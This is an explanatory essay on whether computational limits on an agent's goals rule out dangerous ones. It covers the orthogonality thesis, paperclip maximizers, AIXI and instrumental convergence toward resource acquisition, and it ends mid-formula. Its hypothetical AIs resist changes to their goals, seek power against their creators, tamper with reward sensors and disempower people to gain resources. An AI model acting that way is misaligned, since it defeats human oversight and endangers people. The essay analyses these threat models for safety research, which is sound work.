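# Do computational limits on an agent's goals rule out the dangerous ones?

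## What are the computational caveats, and what would they have to exclude?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, among possible minds, intelligence places almost no restriction on ultimate goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012, and it has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. It plays a fairly modest role in those arguments, which is to rebut the idea that a sufficiently clever machine would have to notice that its aims were silly or cruel and adopt better ones.

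Defenders of the thesis accept that it has exceptions. Some goals would not fit in any memory, others give an agent nothing useful to compute, and a few would ruin the intelligence of any agent that held them. These computational caveats are limits on goals that come from memory, computing time, available concepts or self-reference. The question is whether they rule out any dangerous goals.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described one that is a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. It resists any attempt to alter its goal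 and turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The wiki article *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, edited by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, credits the example to a mailing-list post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Steel, electricity, metallurgy and staying switched on are instrumental goals for such a machine, because it pursues them only to get more paperclips.

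### The thesis and its two strengths

Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point represents an agent that could in principle exist, including one that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate decimals of pi forever.

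Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not wisdom. So a philosopher who believes that a fully rational being would be moral can still accept the thesis, provided she allows that something could plan extremely well without being fully rational.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that for any tractable goal, meaning one where it is possible to work out how to advance it, some possible agent optimizes for that goal. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient, or blind to some fact about itself, and that it is no harder to create than its intelligence and the tractability of its goal require.

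Yudkowsky argues for the strong form by imagining that powerful aliens offer humanity a galaxy's worth of resources for every paperclip. Nobody would find the work intellectually strange. People would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and search for plans with high yields. They would also keep eating and doing science, because starving or ignorant people make few paperclips. If the same estimating and searching directly determined a machine's choices, with no payment involved, that machine would be a paperclip maximizer, and none of the reasoning would have to change. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the argument in *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Their example there is a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family and doesn't stop on realising that cubes are boring.

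Both forms of the orthogonality thesis claim that at least one suitable design exists, so an architecture that can hold only certain goals does not refute them. Yudkowsky gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only care about functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and that nobody could easily rework to care about diamonds. The word "tractable" covers only the problem of finding actions in the world that achieve the goal. If every goal except kindness to sapient life turned out to be peculiarly hard to keep, or to build into a successor, Yudkowsky would count that as evidence against orthogonality rather than excuse those goals as intractable, so the strong form could turn out to be false.

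### The conceded limits

The most obvious caveat is storage. The first of Bostrom's "weak constraints" is that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because they would take too much memory. He adds that an agent only really has a goal if the goal is connected to its decision-making machinery, which also takes processing power. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, applies the same idea to minds of any size. An agent can't function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is.

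Nearly all mathematically possible goals are too complex for any physical agent to hold. A toy world with only 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A goal that sorts those states into good and bad without any pattern takes one bit per state to store, and nearly all the possible ways to sort them are patternless.

Other goals are easy to state but hopeless to pursue. Yudkowsky's example is to make the SHA512 hash of a digitized description of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard function that scrambles any file into 512 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to get a chosen output, and trying inputs would take about 2⁵¹² attempts on average. For this goal, even one deliberate attempt would require knowing and setting the state of the whole universe. People would have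 no idea how to achieve it even if aliens offered to pay them.

No outcome can satisfy a contradictory goal, such as Yudkowsky's example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong thinks an agent could still have such a goal. For example, an intelligence might try to disprove modus ponens (the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A then B") within classical logic. It would quickly see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

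A contradictory goal can leave an agent with no reason to choose one action over another. Consider an expected-utility maximizer, which scores each outcome *o* with a utility function *U* and picks the action *a* with the highest probability-weighted score, the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*) over all outcomes. Let *U* be 1 if the number of apples is both even and odd, and 0 otherwise. If the agent is certain of its arithmetic, it gives the impossible outcome probability zero whatever it does, so every action scores zero. If it doubts its arithmetic even slightly, one action may score slightly higher than another, which gives the agent a reason to act. This caveat therefore makes the goal harmless only for agents that are certain it can't be achieved.

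A goal can also be framed in concepts that turn out to be false. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI told to maximize the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Later it reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that souls don't exist, so its goal refers to nothing. More generally, de Blanc (2011) pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a goal stated in terms of one model of the world may not be well defined in the model that replaces it.

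Tegmark exempts goals expressed purely in physical quantities, such as energy or arrangements of particles, because those stay well defined however much the agent learns. But he sees no reason to expect such a goal to keep humanity alive, and he suspects that a superintelligence with a rigorously defined goal could achieve it better by eliminating people. So on his account, the goals that best stay well defined as the agent learns include some of the worst ones.

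The last group consists of goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Bostrom mentions a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for very long. Armstrong adds an indirect version, in which the agent wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient, and a mathematical one, in which it wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove. Roughly, each time an agent with Armstrong's mathematical goal becomes more intelligent, the statement it has to prove changes.

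### Armstrong's repair

Because of such cases, Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false. He then restricts it: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He doesn't claim to prove this for machines that people could actually build. For those, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's possible final goals, with the same two exclusions. He thinks this weaker version keeps "nearly all the relevant practical implications" of the strong thesis.

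He argues that such agents can exist by showing what denying it would imply. If no efficient real-world agent could have a goal G, then a rich human society that badly wanted to design such an agent must fail, even with a million years to do it. The society could not even pursue G itself, since a society organised around G would be an efficient agent with that goal. This is very hard to believe when G is making paperclips.

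But the repair covers only some of the caveats. It doesn't mention false concepts, and Armstrong explicitly sets aside the difficulties of measuring whether a goal has been met. He also sets aside change over time, treating the thesis as a claim about possible states of an agent. A goal that became incoherent as the agent learned more would still pass his test if a highly intelligent agent could have it for a moment.

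*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares Bostrom's 2012 paragraph, which calls the constraints "weak", with the version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which keeps the constraints but drops the adjective. The essay argues that limits of memory and processing put indefinitely large sets of possible goals beyond the reach of any given mind, that many other goals cannot last because they undermine themselves, and that all this defeats the thesis instead of merely qualifying it. It is right that these limits exclude most possible goals, as the 300-fact world shows, but many dangerous goals could still remain. The essay also grants that goals among possible intelligences may vary far more than human intuition suggests.

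Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) raises the question of whether intelligence and goals might be incompatible at the high end as well as the low end. Bostrom's memory constraint applies only to feeble minds, which nobody worries about. More memory and computing time loosen that constraint, but the heaven-seeking AI's problem arose because it learned more. So we can't assume that every caveat fades as agents become more capable.

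### What would have to go

Here, a dangerous goal is a final goal that would give a highly capable agent sufficient reason to disempower people or take the resources they live on. The goal need not involve malice or even be about people. Bostrom's pi-calculator, for example, has the final goal of calculating as many decimals of pi as possible. It may cooperate with people while that yields the most decimals, but once it expects to calculate more by destroying the human species, it has sufficient reason to do so.

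Making paperclips is one example of a whole class of such goals. According to Multicore and colleagues, whoever devised the example chose paperclips because nobody was likely to build a paperclip-maximizing AI and because paperclips, unlike wars or cancer cures, provoke little emotion. An optimizer for eliminating cancer could likewise succeed by killing everyone who might get it. One designed to increase smiles could rearrange human faces or cover the galaxy in tiny smiling faces.

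The paperclip goal, like those involving smiles, decimals of pi and titanium cubes, is a maximizing goal. Such a goal ranks outcomes by how much of something they contain, and no amount is enough. Despite their different contents, these goals all give an agent reason to gather matter and energy. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that many final goals call for the same means. An objection that ruled out only paperclips would leave the cubes, so a caveat has to apply to what all maximizing goals have in common if it is to protect anyone.

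The caveats show that some goals are impossible to hold, to advance or to keep. To remove the danger, they would have to exclude every dangerous goal or make such goals much less likely. Total exclusion fails if even one dangerous goal remains possible, and "as many paperclips as possible" is a strong candidate. People remember the idea easily and run factories based on it. It contains no contradiction and doesn't refer to its holder's intelligence. The caveat about concepts applies most strongly, because a paperclip is an everyday object and not a physical quantity. An agent that came to see the world as particles would need some way to tell which arrangements of them still count as paperclips.

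Whether a hostile superintelligence is possible and how likely it is are separate questions, which the literature has often blurred. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses advocates of AI safety work of sliding between the claims that a hostile superintelligence is possible, that there is a substantial chance of one, and that one is nearly certain because intelligence tells us almost nothing about motives. According to the post, arguments for the possibility have virtually no bearing on the probability.

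That is right, and the thesis's main defenders say much the same. Bostrom notes that his thesis does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Yudkowsky describes orthogonality as a statement about possible designs, not about what a researcher would want to build, and he and Soares add that it leaves open which preferences are easy to instil. The thesis does support a limit on confidence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues roughly that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or avoid power, so if most possible goals favour seeking power, nobody should be extremely sure before deployment that the system won't seek it.

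The computational caveats are also claims about which goals are possible. Even if they rule out a vast range of goals, critics can't infer from that how often developers will build agents with the dangerous goals that remain. Excluding goals that no agent could act on might even raise the proportion that are dangerous.

There are three separate questions about such an agent: whether it can exist, whether it would stay as it is, and whether it is likely to arise. An agent with the five-planet goal cannot exist. The mind that wants to be stupid can exist, but it won't stay as it is, and Armstrong finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent. The heaven-seeking AI can exist until its science improves. To cause a catastrophe, an agent with a dangerous goal has to arise and then keep the goal long enough to act on it, which may be much less than forever.

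Recent critics mostly accept that a highly intelligent agent with dangerous goals could exist. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, for instance, concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but denies that we should expect a reflective, self-improving intelligence to remain one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the familiar scenarios highly unrealistic, because classical decision theory assumes that knowledge is separate from values, while what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence produced by something like evolution will have arbitrary goals, but it doesn't show that no other process could produce a mind whose knowledge and values are separate.

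## How much does it cost to represent and pursue a maximizing goal?

An agent needs memory to store its goal, and computing time to score the outcomes it predicts and to search for plans with high scores. A goal can require little of one of these and an infeasible amount of another. Yudkowsky's hash goal, for instance, takes a sentence to store, but nobody could find a plan that advances it. The main reply to the computational caveats is that "as many paperclips as possible" takes little memory to store and little computing time to score outcomes or search for plans, so any agent clever enough to be dangerous would have the resources to pursue it.

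### Storing the goal

One way to make strong orthogonality precise is to state it in terms of description length, the number of bits in the shortest specification of something. It then becomes a claim about the shortest program for an agent:

L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal) + constant

The constant covers the code that connects the goal to the decision-making machinery. Someone who denies strong orthogonality has to add another term to the right-hand side. That term might represent the extra machinery that stops a very intelligent paperclip maximizer from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and it would presumably grow as the agent got smarter.

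If anything, the formula overstates the cost, because it charges the agent for describing a paperclip from scratch. An agent that can run a wire factory already has the concept of a paperclip in its world model, its internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. The goal only has to pick that concept out, much as a page reference saves copying out the page. So the quantity that matters is the description length of the goal given everything the agent already knows:

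L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal | intelligence) + constant

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates how little space a model might need to point to one of its concepts as a goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵) that could in principle become goals, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. If each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network) stores one bit, the pointer takes up one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. Representing the concept itself takes far more, around a million parameters for a concept like honesty by Carlsmith's deliberately high estimate, but the model needs that anyway to understand the world. Adding "as many as possible" to the goal takes very little extra space, since the same instruction works for anything countable.

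Some concepts may take fewer bits to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines a model whose concepts are listed in order of simplicity, with pleasure at position 15 and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, at position 125,355. In binary, 15 takes 4 bits to write and 125,355 takes 17, so pointing to *wabi-sabi* as a goal takes only 13 more bits than pointing to pleasure.

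He rightly doubts that anyone should rely on this picture. A trained network may have nothing like a numbered list of concepts or a slot that holds the chosen one. Some goals may also need extra parameters for the kinds of reasoning they require. Description length also depends on the language used. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with a fixed translation program, but that program could easily be longer than 50 bits. The estimate supports only the rough claim that the goal's description is very small compared with the rest of the agent.

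Some experimental evidence supports the general idea that redirecting what a model already has takes few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a language model with about 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers, totaling 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices spread the influence of these numbers through the network. With reinforcement learning, which here meant rewarding correct final answers, the model's score on a standard set of mathematical word problems rose from 76% to 91%. When they instead trained the 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, the score reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a demonstration forces the model to store a lot of irrelevant detail, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant to the task.

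Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance. But the training changed a skill, and the experiment doesn't show what, if anything, the model pursues for its own sake. Much of the skill was probably already there, and they note that this family of models may have been trained on similar problems before. The result shows that 26 bytes can greatly change how a model uses what it has already learned, but not whether a final goal would be as easy to change.

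A pointer is a compact way to represent a goal only if the agent's model of the world contains something for it to point to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an analysis of learned systems that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective, gives human evolution as an example. Early humans could not have inferred that DNA exists from anything they saw or heard. To care directly about spreading their genes, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of the many things that affect reproduction. Food and pain, by contrast, have very short descriptions because they relate directly to the senses.

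The storage a goal requires therefore depends on what the agent knows, so strictly speaking, goals and knowledge are not fully independent, though the word "orthogonal" suggests they are. But the storage caveat does not exclude dangerous goals, because the more an agent knows, the more things it can aim at using a few dozen bits. These include paperclips, smiles, decimals of pi and human welfare.

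### Scoring a predicted outcome

When an agent considers a plan, it predicts what would happen and then works out how well that would serve its goal. The more time it spends judging outcomes, the less it has to consider other plans.

Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 units of computation for one decision, and predicting the outcome of each plan takes 1,000 units. If checking an outcome against the goal takes *c* units, the agent can consider 1,000,000 / (1,000 + *c*) plans. It can consider about 999 plans if the check takes 1 unit, such as reading off an estimated number of paperclips, but only 500 if the check takes 1,000 units, as much as the prediction.

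Considering half as many plans doesn't make an agent's decision half as good. Suppose the agent draws its plans at random and their values follow a bell curve. The table shows the average value of the best plan it finds, in standard deviations above a typical plan.

| Cost of one check | Plans considered | Average value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 3.0 |
| 9,000 | 100 | 2.5 |
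| 99,000 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | none |

In this example, making the check take a thousand times as much computation barely affects the agent. It becomes incompetent only when checking takes far longer than predicting. Armstrong's agent, which needs twenty years each time it checks its goal, belongs in the bottom row.

These numbers depend on the assumption of random sampling. A planner that checks and improves each plan step by step might lose more when the check takes a lot of computation, and in close competition with rivals a small loss could matter. But the agent can save computation by screening plans with a rough check first. If the rough check takes 1 unit, the agent could screen 900 plans and still run the full 1,000-unit check on the best 99.

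Once an agent has predicted what a plan would do, scoring the outcome by its number of paperclips takes little extra computation. If the agent predicts that the plan would build forty factories and keep them running for thirty years, it only has to multiply to estimate how many paperclips they would make. A goal such as human flourishing might require much more computation, because the agent would have to model what life was like for the people in each outcome.

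According to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, natural selection did some of humans' computing in advance by giving them goals that are easy to assess, such as food, community and mating, which were correlated with survival and reproduction in the ancestral environment. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Similarly, if training penalises slow computation, it may favour a stand-in that is quicker to evaluate than the intended objective, even if the two don't match perfectly, because the agent can use the time it saves to make better plans.

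This argument is theoretical, not experimental, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong about the direction of the pressure. The computation needed for scoring counts against goals that are difficult to evaluate, but a count of objects is one of the easiest for an agent to evaluate, so this caveat does very little to exclude maximizing goals.

### Searching for better plans

A perfect paperclip maximizer is impossible in the sense that nobody could compute the plan that leads to the most paperclips. For some kinds of planning problem, the obstacle is mathematical. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites proofs that planning is undecidable in general for an agent that sees only part of its environment, so no program gives the right answer in every case.

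An agent can pursue a maximizing goal without ever reaching the best possible outcome. An agent that maximizes paperclips, for example, needs to tell which of two plans will probably lead to more paperclips, and to come up with plans that beat its current best. Chess programs have worked like this for decades. Exhaustive search would solve chess if computing power were unlimited. No program can search that far, but the best ones still beat every human player.

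Much of the difficulty of pursuing a maximizing goal comes from requiring the exact best action, as the theory of AIXI shows. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent that learns about an unknown environment and collects as much reward from it as possible. Leike and Hutter prove that no ordinary computer could even approximate AIXI as originally defined, however long it ran. Part of the reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, in which case either will do, but a program checking whether they are tied may never finish.

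An agent that settles for coming within a small margin of the best avoids the problem with ties. Leike and Hutter also change the definition of long-run value slightly, and obtain an "anytime" algorithm for such an agent, one that has a provisional answer whenever it stops and eventually gets close to the right one. Computers can therefore approximate this agent, though they can't approximate one that must find the exact best. Nobody can tell in advance how long the algorithm will take to get close, so it is nowhere near a practical program.

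Some goals have no best plan. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this often happens with goals that depend on the entire infinite future rather than on what happens by a particular date. For example, suppose an immortal agent that wants to maximize paperclips can double its factories every year, or at any point convert them all into one final batch of paperclips. It can always make a bigger batch by waiting another year, but if it waits forever, it makes no paperclips.

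A designer could repair this goal by setting a deadline or giving less weight to later paperclips. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists when the agent's utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future have little effect on utility. Without any repair, the agent might never make a paperclip, but it would keep building factories for as long as it could, which could still harm people living where it wanted to build.

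A maximizer would be unable to pursue its goal if it couldn't tell better plans from worse ones. With paperclips, two machines usually make more than one does, a jammed machine makes fewer, and an engineer can often guess which adjustments will help. The agent can learn from these graded results. The hash goal is also a maximizing goal in form, since the aim is to produce a certain result "as often as possible", but no plan is predictably better than any other. Changing one detail of the universe's state completely scrambles the output, so coming close on one attempt doesn't help the agent with the next.

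So an agent can pursue a goal only if it can predict that some plans will serve the goal better than others. The goal being countable is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. An agent that only wants to eliminate one particular disease either succeeds or fails, but it can still prefer a plan with a 20% chance of success to one with a 10% chance. The exception for intractable goals is therefore narrow. It applies only when the agent can't improve its odds of success, and few of the goals that people worry about are like that.

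### The aliens who pay for paperclips

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips is meant to show that nothing else about the goal requires extra computation. Working out how to earn the payment doesn't depend on liking paperclips. So an agent that simply wants paperclips can make them at least as well as a person, or a superintelligent version of that person, could make them for the payment.

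The supplement to If Anyone Builds It gives an everyday example. One person learns carpentry because she needs a table, and her neighbour learns it because he enjoys it. The wood behaves the same way for both of them. In principle, pursuing something for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means.

Part of the argument's appeal is that the agent only has to work out facts. Yudkowsky relates this to David Hume's observation that statements about what ought to be seem different in kind from statements about what is. A paperclip maximizer that takes a person apart for raw materials has worked out, perhaps correctly, that this leads to more paperclips. It isn't disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because that value never enters its calculation.

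Yudkowsky argues that an agent that only wants to make paperclips would still study electromagnetism if doing so led to more paperclips, provided it was at least as good as its critics at estimating such things. He is responding to the objection that such a narrow agent would be bad at science because it would have no curiosity, and that more inquisitive minds would overtake it. In his view, anyone who makes this objection is claiming to know a better policy for making paperclips than the agent does. His argument seems right for research with a foreseeable use. It is less obviously right for discoveries that come from aimless interest, but an agent that knew the history of science could set aside time for undirected research too.

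The analogy between being paid to make paperclips and simply wanting them has two weak points. First, people who work for the aliens can learn what counts as a paperclip from what the aliens pay for. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has nobody to ask, which may become a pressing problem if its concepts change. Second, the paid workers still have all their human values, which give them a reason to want the galaxy's worth of resources. The thought experiment therefore shows that human intelligence can serve a paperclip goal, but not that this intelligence would still work without human values, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds that the intelligence of evolved creatures is inherently tied to their values.

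Whether real agents' goals can be separated so cleanly from the rest of their minds is partly an empirical question, but the thought experiment works well as an argument about how much computation a goal requires. Payment gives people a motive but no knowledge of metallurgy, so if the search for good plans is manageable with the payment, it should be just as manageable without it.

### Armstrong's constructive argument

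Armstrong tries to establish the same conclusion by describing suitable agents. If someone can measure whether a goal has been achieved, they can set up a signal that rewards an agent for achieving it. AIXI will then pursue that reward, whatever the goal was. Because AIXI could never exist physically, Armstrong next imagines an AIXI-like super-agent that has to design an agent that could. The super-agent looks for the design that best serves its goal within the limits of the real world. If it can succeed, then a highly intelligent agent with that goal is physically possible.

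AIXI's indifference to the content of the goal is visible in its definition. It treats every computable environment, including every computable rule for giving out rewards, as a hypothesis about the world, and it favours simple hypotheses. In outline, it chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, K(ν) is the description length of ν, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν, usually with later rewards counting for less. An environment that takes 10 more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. Nothing in the formula says what the rewards are for. They could be for paperclips or for acts of kindness.

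The human society that fails after a million years of trying is only one of the things that Armstrong thinks a denier has to believe in. If no efficient real-world agent could have some goal G of feasible complexity, the denier must also assert the following:

- A being with goal G and arbitrarily great resources, intelligence and time would fail to design such an agent.
- Every possible alien society would fail too, both at designing one and at achieving G through its own efforts.
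- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient intelligence to follow G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

The list is less damaging to critics than it looks. As Armstrong says himself, these claims all follow from the original denial, so a critic with a good reason for the denial could accept them too. The super-agent, in particular, adds little independent support because it succeeds only if there is an efficient agent with goal G for it to find, which is the point in dispute.

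There is evidence, however, about what a human society could achieve. People have organised themselves around a great variety of aims, and they already make paperclips in enormous numbers. But Armstrong allows the society to be motivated by a threat from some powerful being, in which case it would pursue G only to survive. His argument then has to infer, like the one about the aliens, that an agent could do without an incentive what people could do with one.

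AIXI is a weaker foundation than Armstrong suggests when he calls it the theoretically best of all agents that maximize a reward signal. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it is best in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average across all computable environments, with the weights given above. In any particular environment, another agent may do better. The weights also depend on which reference computer is used to measure description length.

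A bad choice of prior can be disastrous. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting beliefs that gives high probability to an environment that will withhold all reward forever if the agent ever departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. Because it doesn't deviate, it never learns that deviating wouldn't end its reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that their results undermine all existing proofs of AIXI's optimality. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the problem remains, though making the agent explore more can alleviate it.

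This weakens the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent more than it weakens the case for orthogonality. The dogmatic prior would cripple an agent rewarded for kindness just as badly as one rewarded for paperclips. Armstrong needs only an extremely capable agent, not the best possible one, as long as its competence doesn't depend on what it is rewarded for.

A separate difficulty is that AIXI needs infinite computing power, and Armstrong admits that even its computable relatives need incredibly large amounts. A critic might suspect that a realistic machine could pursue only some goals. Yudkowsky considers this possibility when discussing research on agents that can examine and modify themselves while keeping their goals. As of early 2017, the most advanced of these designs needed computing time that grew roughly as a double exponential, on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) steps for a problem of size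 *n*. That is about 4 billion steps when *n* is 5 and about 18 billion billion when *n* is 6. All the designs leave the choice of utility function open. To argue from computational limits that every AI will end up valuing sapient life, a critic would have to claim that researchers can make such procedures efficient for protecting sapient life but not for making paperclips. Nobody has offered a reason to expect that, although designs this slow are weak evidence about practical machines.

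Maximizing paperclips is also different from maximizing reward. Wyeth and Hutter point out that standard AIXI can represent only agents that maximize an external reward signal. If such an agent were rewarded according to a sensor that counts paperclips, and could get the reward by tampering with the sensor, it would have no reason to make paperclips. Their own version allows a much wider class of goals, since it can have any continuous utility function over its history of actions and observations. But a warehouse full of paperclips and a perfect fake video of one could still produce the same history, and therefore the same score. Armstrong describes an alternative that avoids this problem, a supercomputer outside the universe that calculates the future course of events and advises an obedient agent inside it. The supercomputer could count the paperclips themselves, though it is even further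 from anything that could exist.

A reward maximizer is hardly a safe exception, however. "As much reward as possible" is itself a maximizing goal, and one of the easiest to evaluate, because the agent can score what has happened so far by adding up numbers from its input. Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at the expense of its creators, whatever rewards they gave it. Yudkowsky reports a related suggestion from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that powerful AI systems with limited resources may be able to reliably keep only some tractable goals, for instance because retraining can properly supervise only direct functions of sense data. Christiano thought this less likely than not, but worth taking seriously. If true, it would considerably restrict the range of possible goals, and might rule out many human-friendly ones.

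None of this shows how hard it would be to build an agent with a particular goal, though Armstrong thinks it raises the odds that people could. If a design has a utility function as a replaceable part, the designer can easily swap one function for another. Many designs, including neural networks, have no such part. For those, he relies partly on the range of human motives, from those of religious saints to those of what he calls "instinctive accountants" and serial killers. He argues that if people can build a human-level AI, they could presumably build one with any goal that some human has had.

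A goal with a short description can still be hard to install. In Carlsmith's illustration, 50 bits are trivial to store, but someone who guessed them blindly would hit the intended concept about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Training is not blind guessing, and its success rate depends on the method. Nearly every concept the agent has takes little storage, so small size doesn't help the builders get the one they want.

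## Why do so many of the remaining goals lead to acquiring resources?

Limits on memory and computing time still allow a great many goals. Also ruling out the goal of making paperclips would not make people much safer, because an agent that wanted to produce smiles or calculate decimals of pi would still have reason to gather matter and energy.

Bostrom developed this idea, instrumental convergence, from earlier work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: surviving, keeping those goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, and most of the dispute is about that inference.

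### Why a modest amount might not be enough

Resources matter most here because people need them to survive. A superintelligence with no rivals might seem to need very few, perhaps only enough computers to run its own mind. People often acquire far more than they need, but much of that is for status, friends or influence, which a solitary machine may not want.

Bostrom thinks this reasoning is badly wrong. With mature technology, an agent could turn almost any matter and energy into whatever it values, or into faster thinking, backup systems and defences. Getting more resources would also take very little effort. Once the agent had launched one working von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself, the copies could gradually colonise much of the observable universe. Even resources of slight use might then be worth collecting.

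Caring less about the distant future wouldn't necessarily stop the expansion, because the agent would discount the drawbacks of expanding along with the benefits. If it gives events a century away a tenth of the weight, both the benefits and the drawbacks of launching a probe a century from now seem a tenth as large.

Even goals that look limited can lead an agent to acquire resources. Bostrom points out that an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet still has a reason to collect resources from everywhere else, because it could use them to build computers that work out better ways of arranging the planet and to build ever stronger defences around it.

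Even the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips would lead an expected-utility maximizer to keep acquiring resources. It could make the paperclips in a minute, but it would never be completely certain that it had succeeded. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong, and that each round of checks and repairs halves that chance. The first round raises the probability of success by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25, and the tenth by about 0.001. The gains never reach zero and the agent cares about nothing else, so it keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

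The argument holds only if the agent, by its own values, gains more from acquiring extra resources than it loses. If each round of checks set this agent back by the equivalent of 0.1 percentage points of success, it would stop after three rounds, because the fourth would add only about 0.06 points. A mild dislike of building laboratories would be enough to make the 32-paperclip goal fairly harmless, but it would hardly affect an agent that expected a trillion more paperclips from each new factory.

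Bostrom names several situations in which an agent may not benefit from acquiring more resources. An agent without cheap technology may find expansion a poor investment. A latecomer's rivals may already own everything within reach. An agent that isn't sure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic problems that he says nobody fully understands. His strongest claims are about a singleton, a single agent that has no serious rivals and can determine what happens globally.

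Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives an example where the condition fails even though the agent has only one goal, which is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the delivery. By contrast, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over the next million years has time to spend the first thousand years building factories.

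### What it takes for an agent to spare a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions use up resources, some produce them, and some are available only to an agent that has the right resources. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states:

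U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

It follows a plan that leads to the highest possible total.

Let *h* be the region where people live. The agent is indifferent to *h* if every state of *h* gives it the same utility. Its only reason to act there is then to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy, but the panels later generate enough to replace it.

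Their Theorem 2 is about an indifferent agent. Let *u* be the best total it can reach outside *h* without taking anything from *h*. Suppose that extra resources would let it carry out a plan *b* outside *h* with U(*b*) > *u*, and that a cheap lunch in *h* would supply those resources without using anything *b* needs. Then every optimal plan takes resources from *h*.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about *h* to some extent. Let Δu_h be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of *h*. Every optimal plan still takes resources from *h* if

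U(*b*) > *u* + Δu_h

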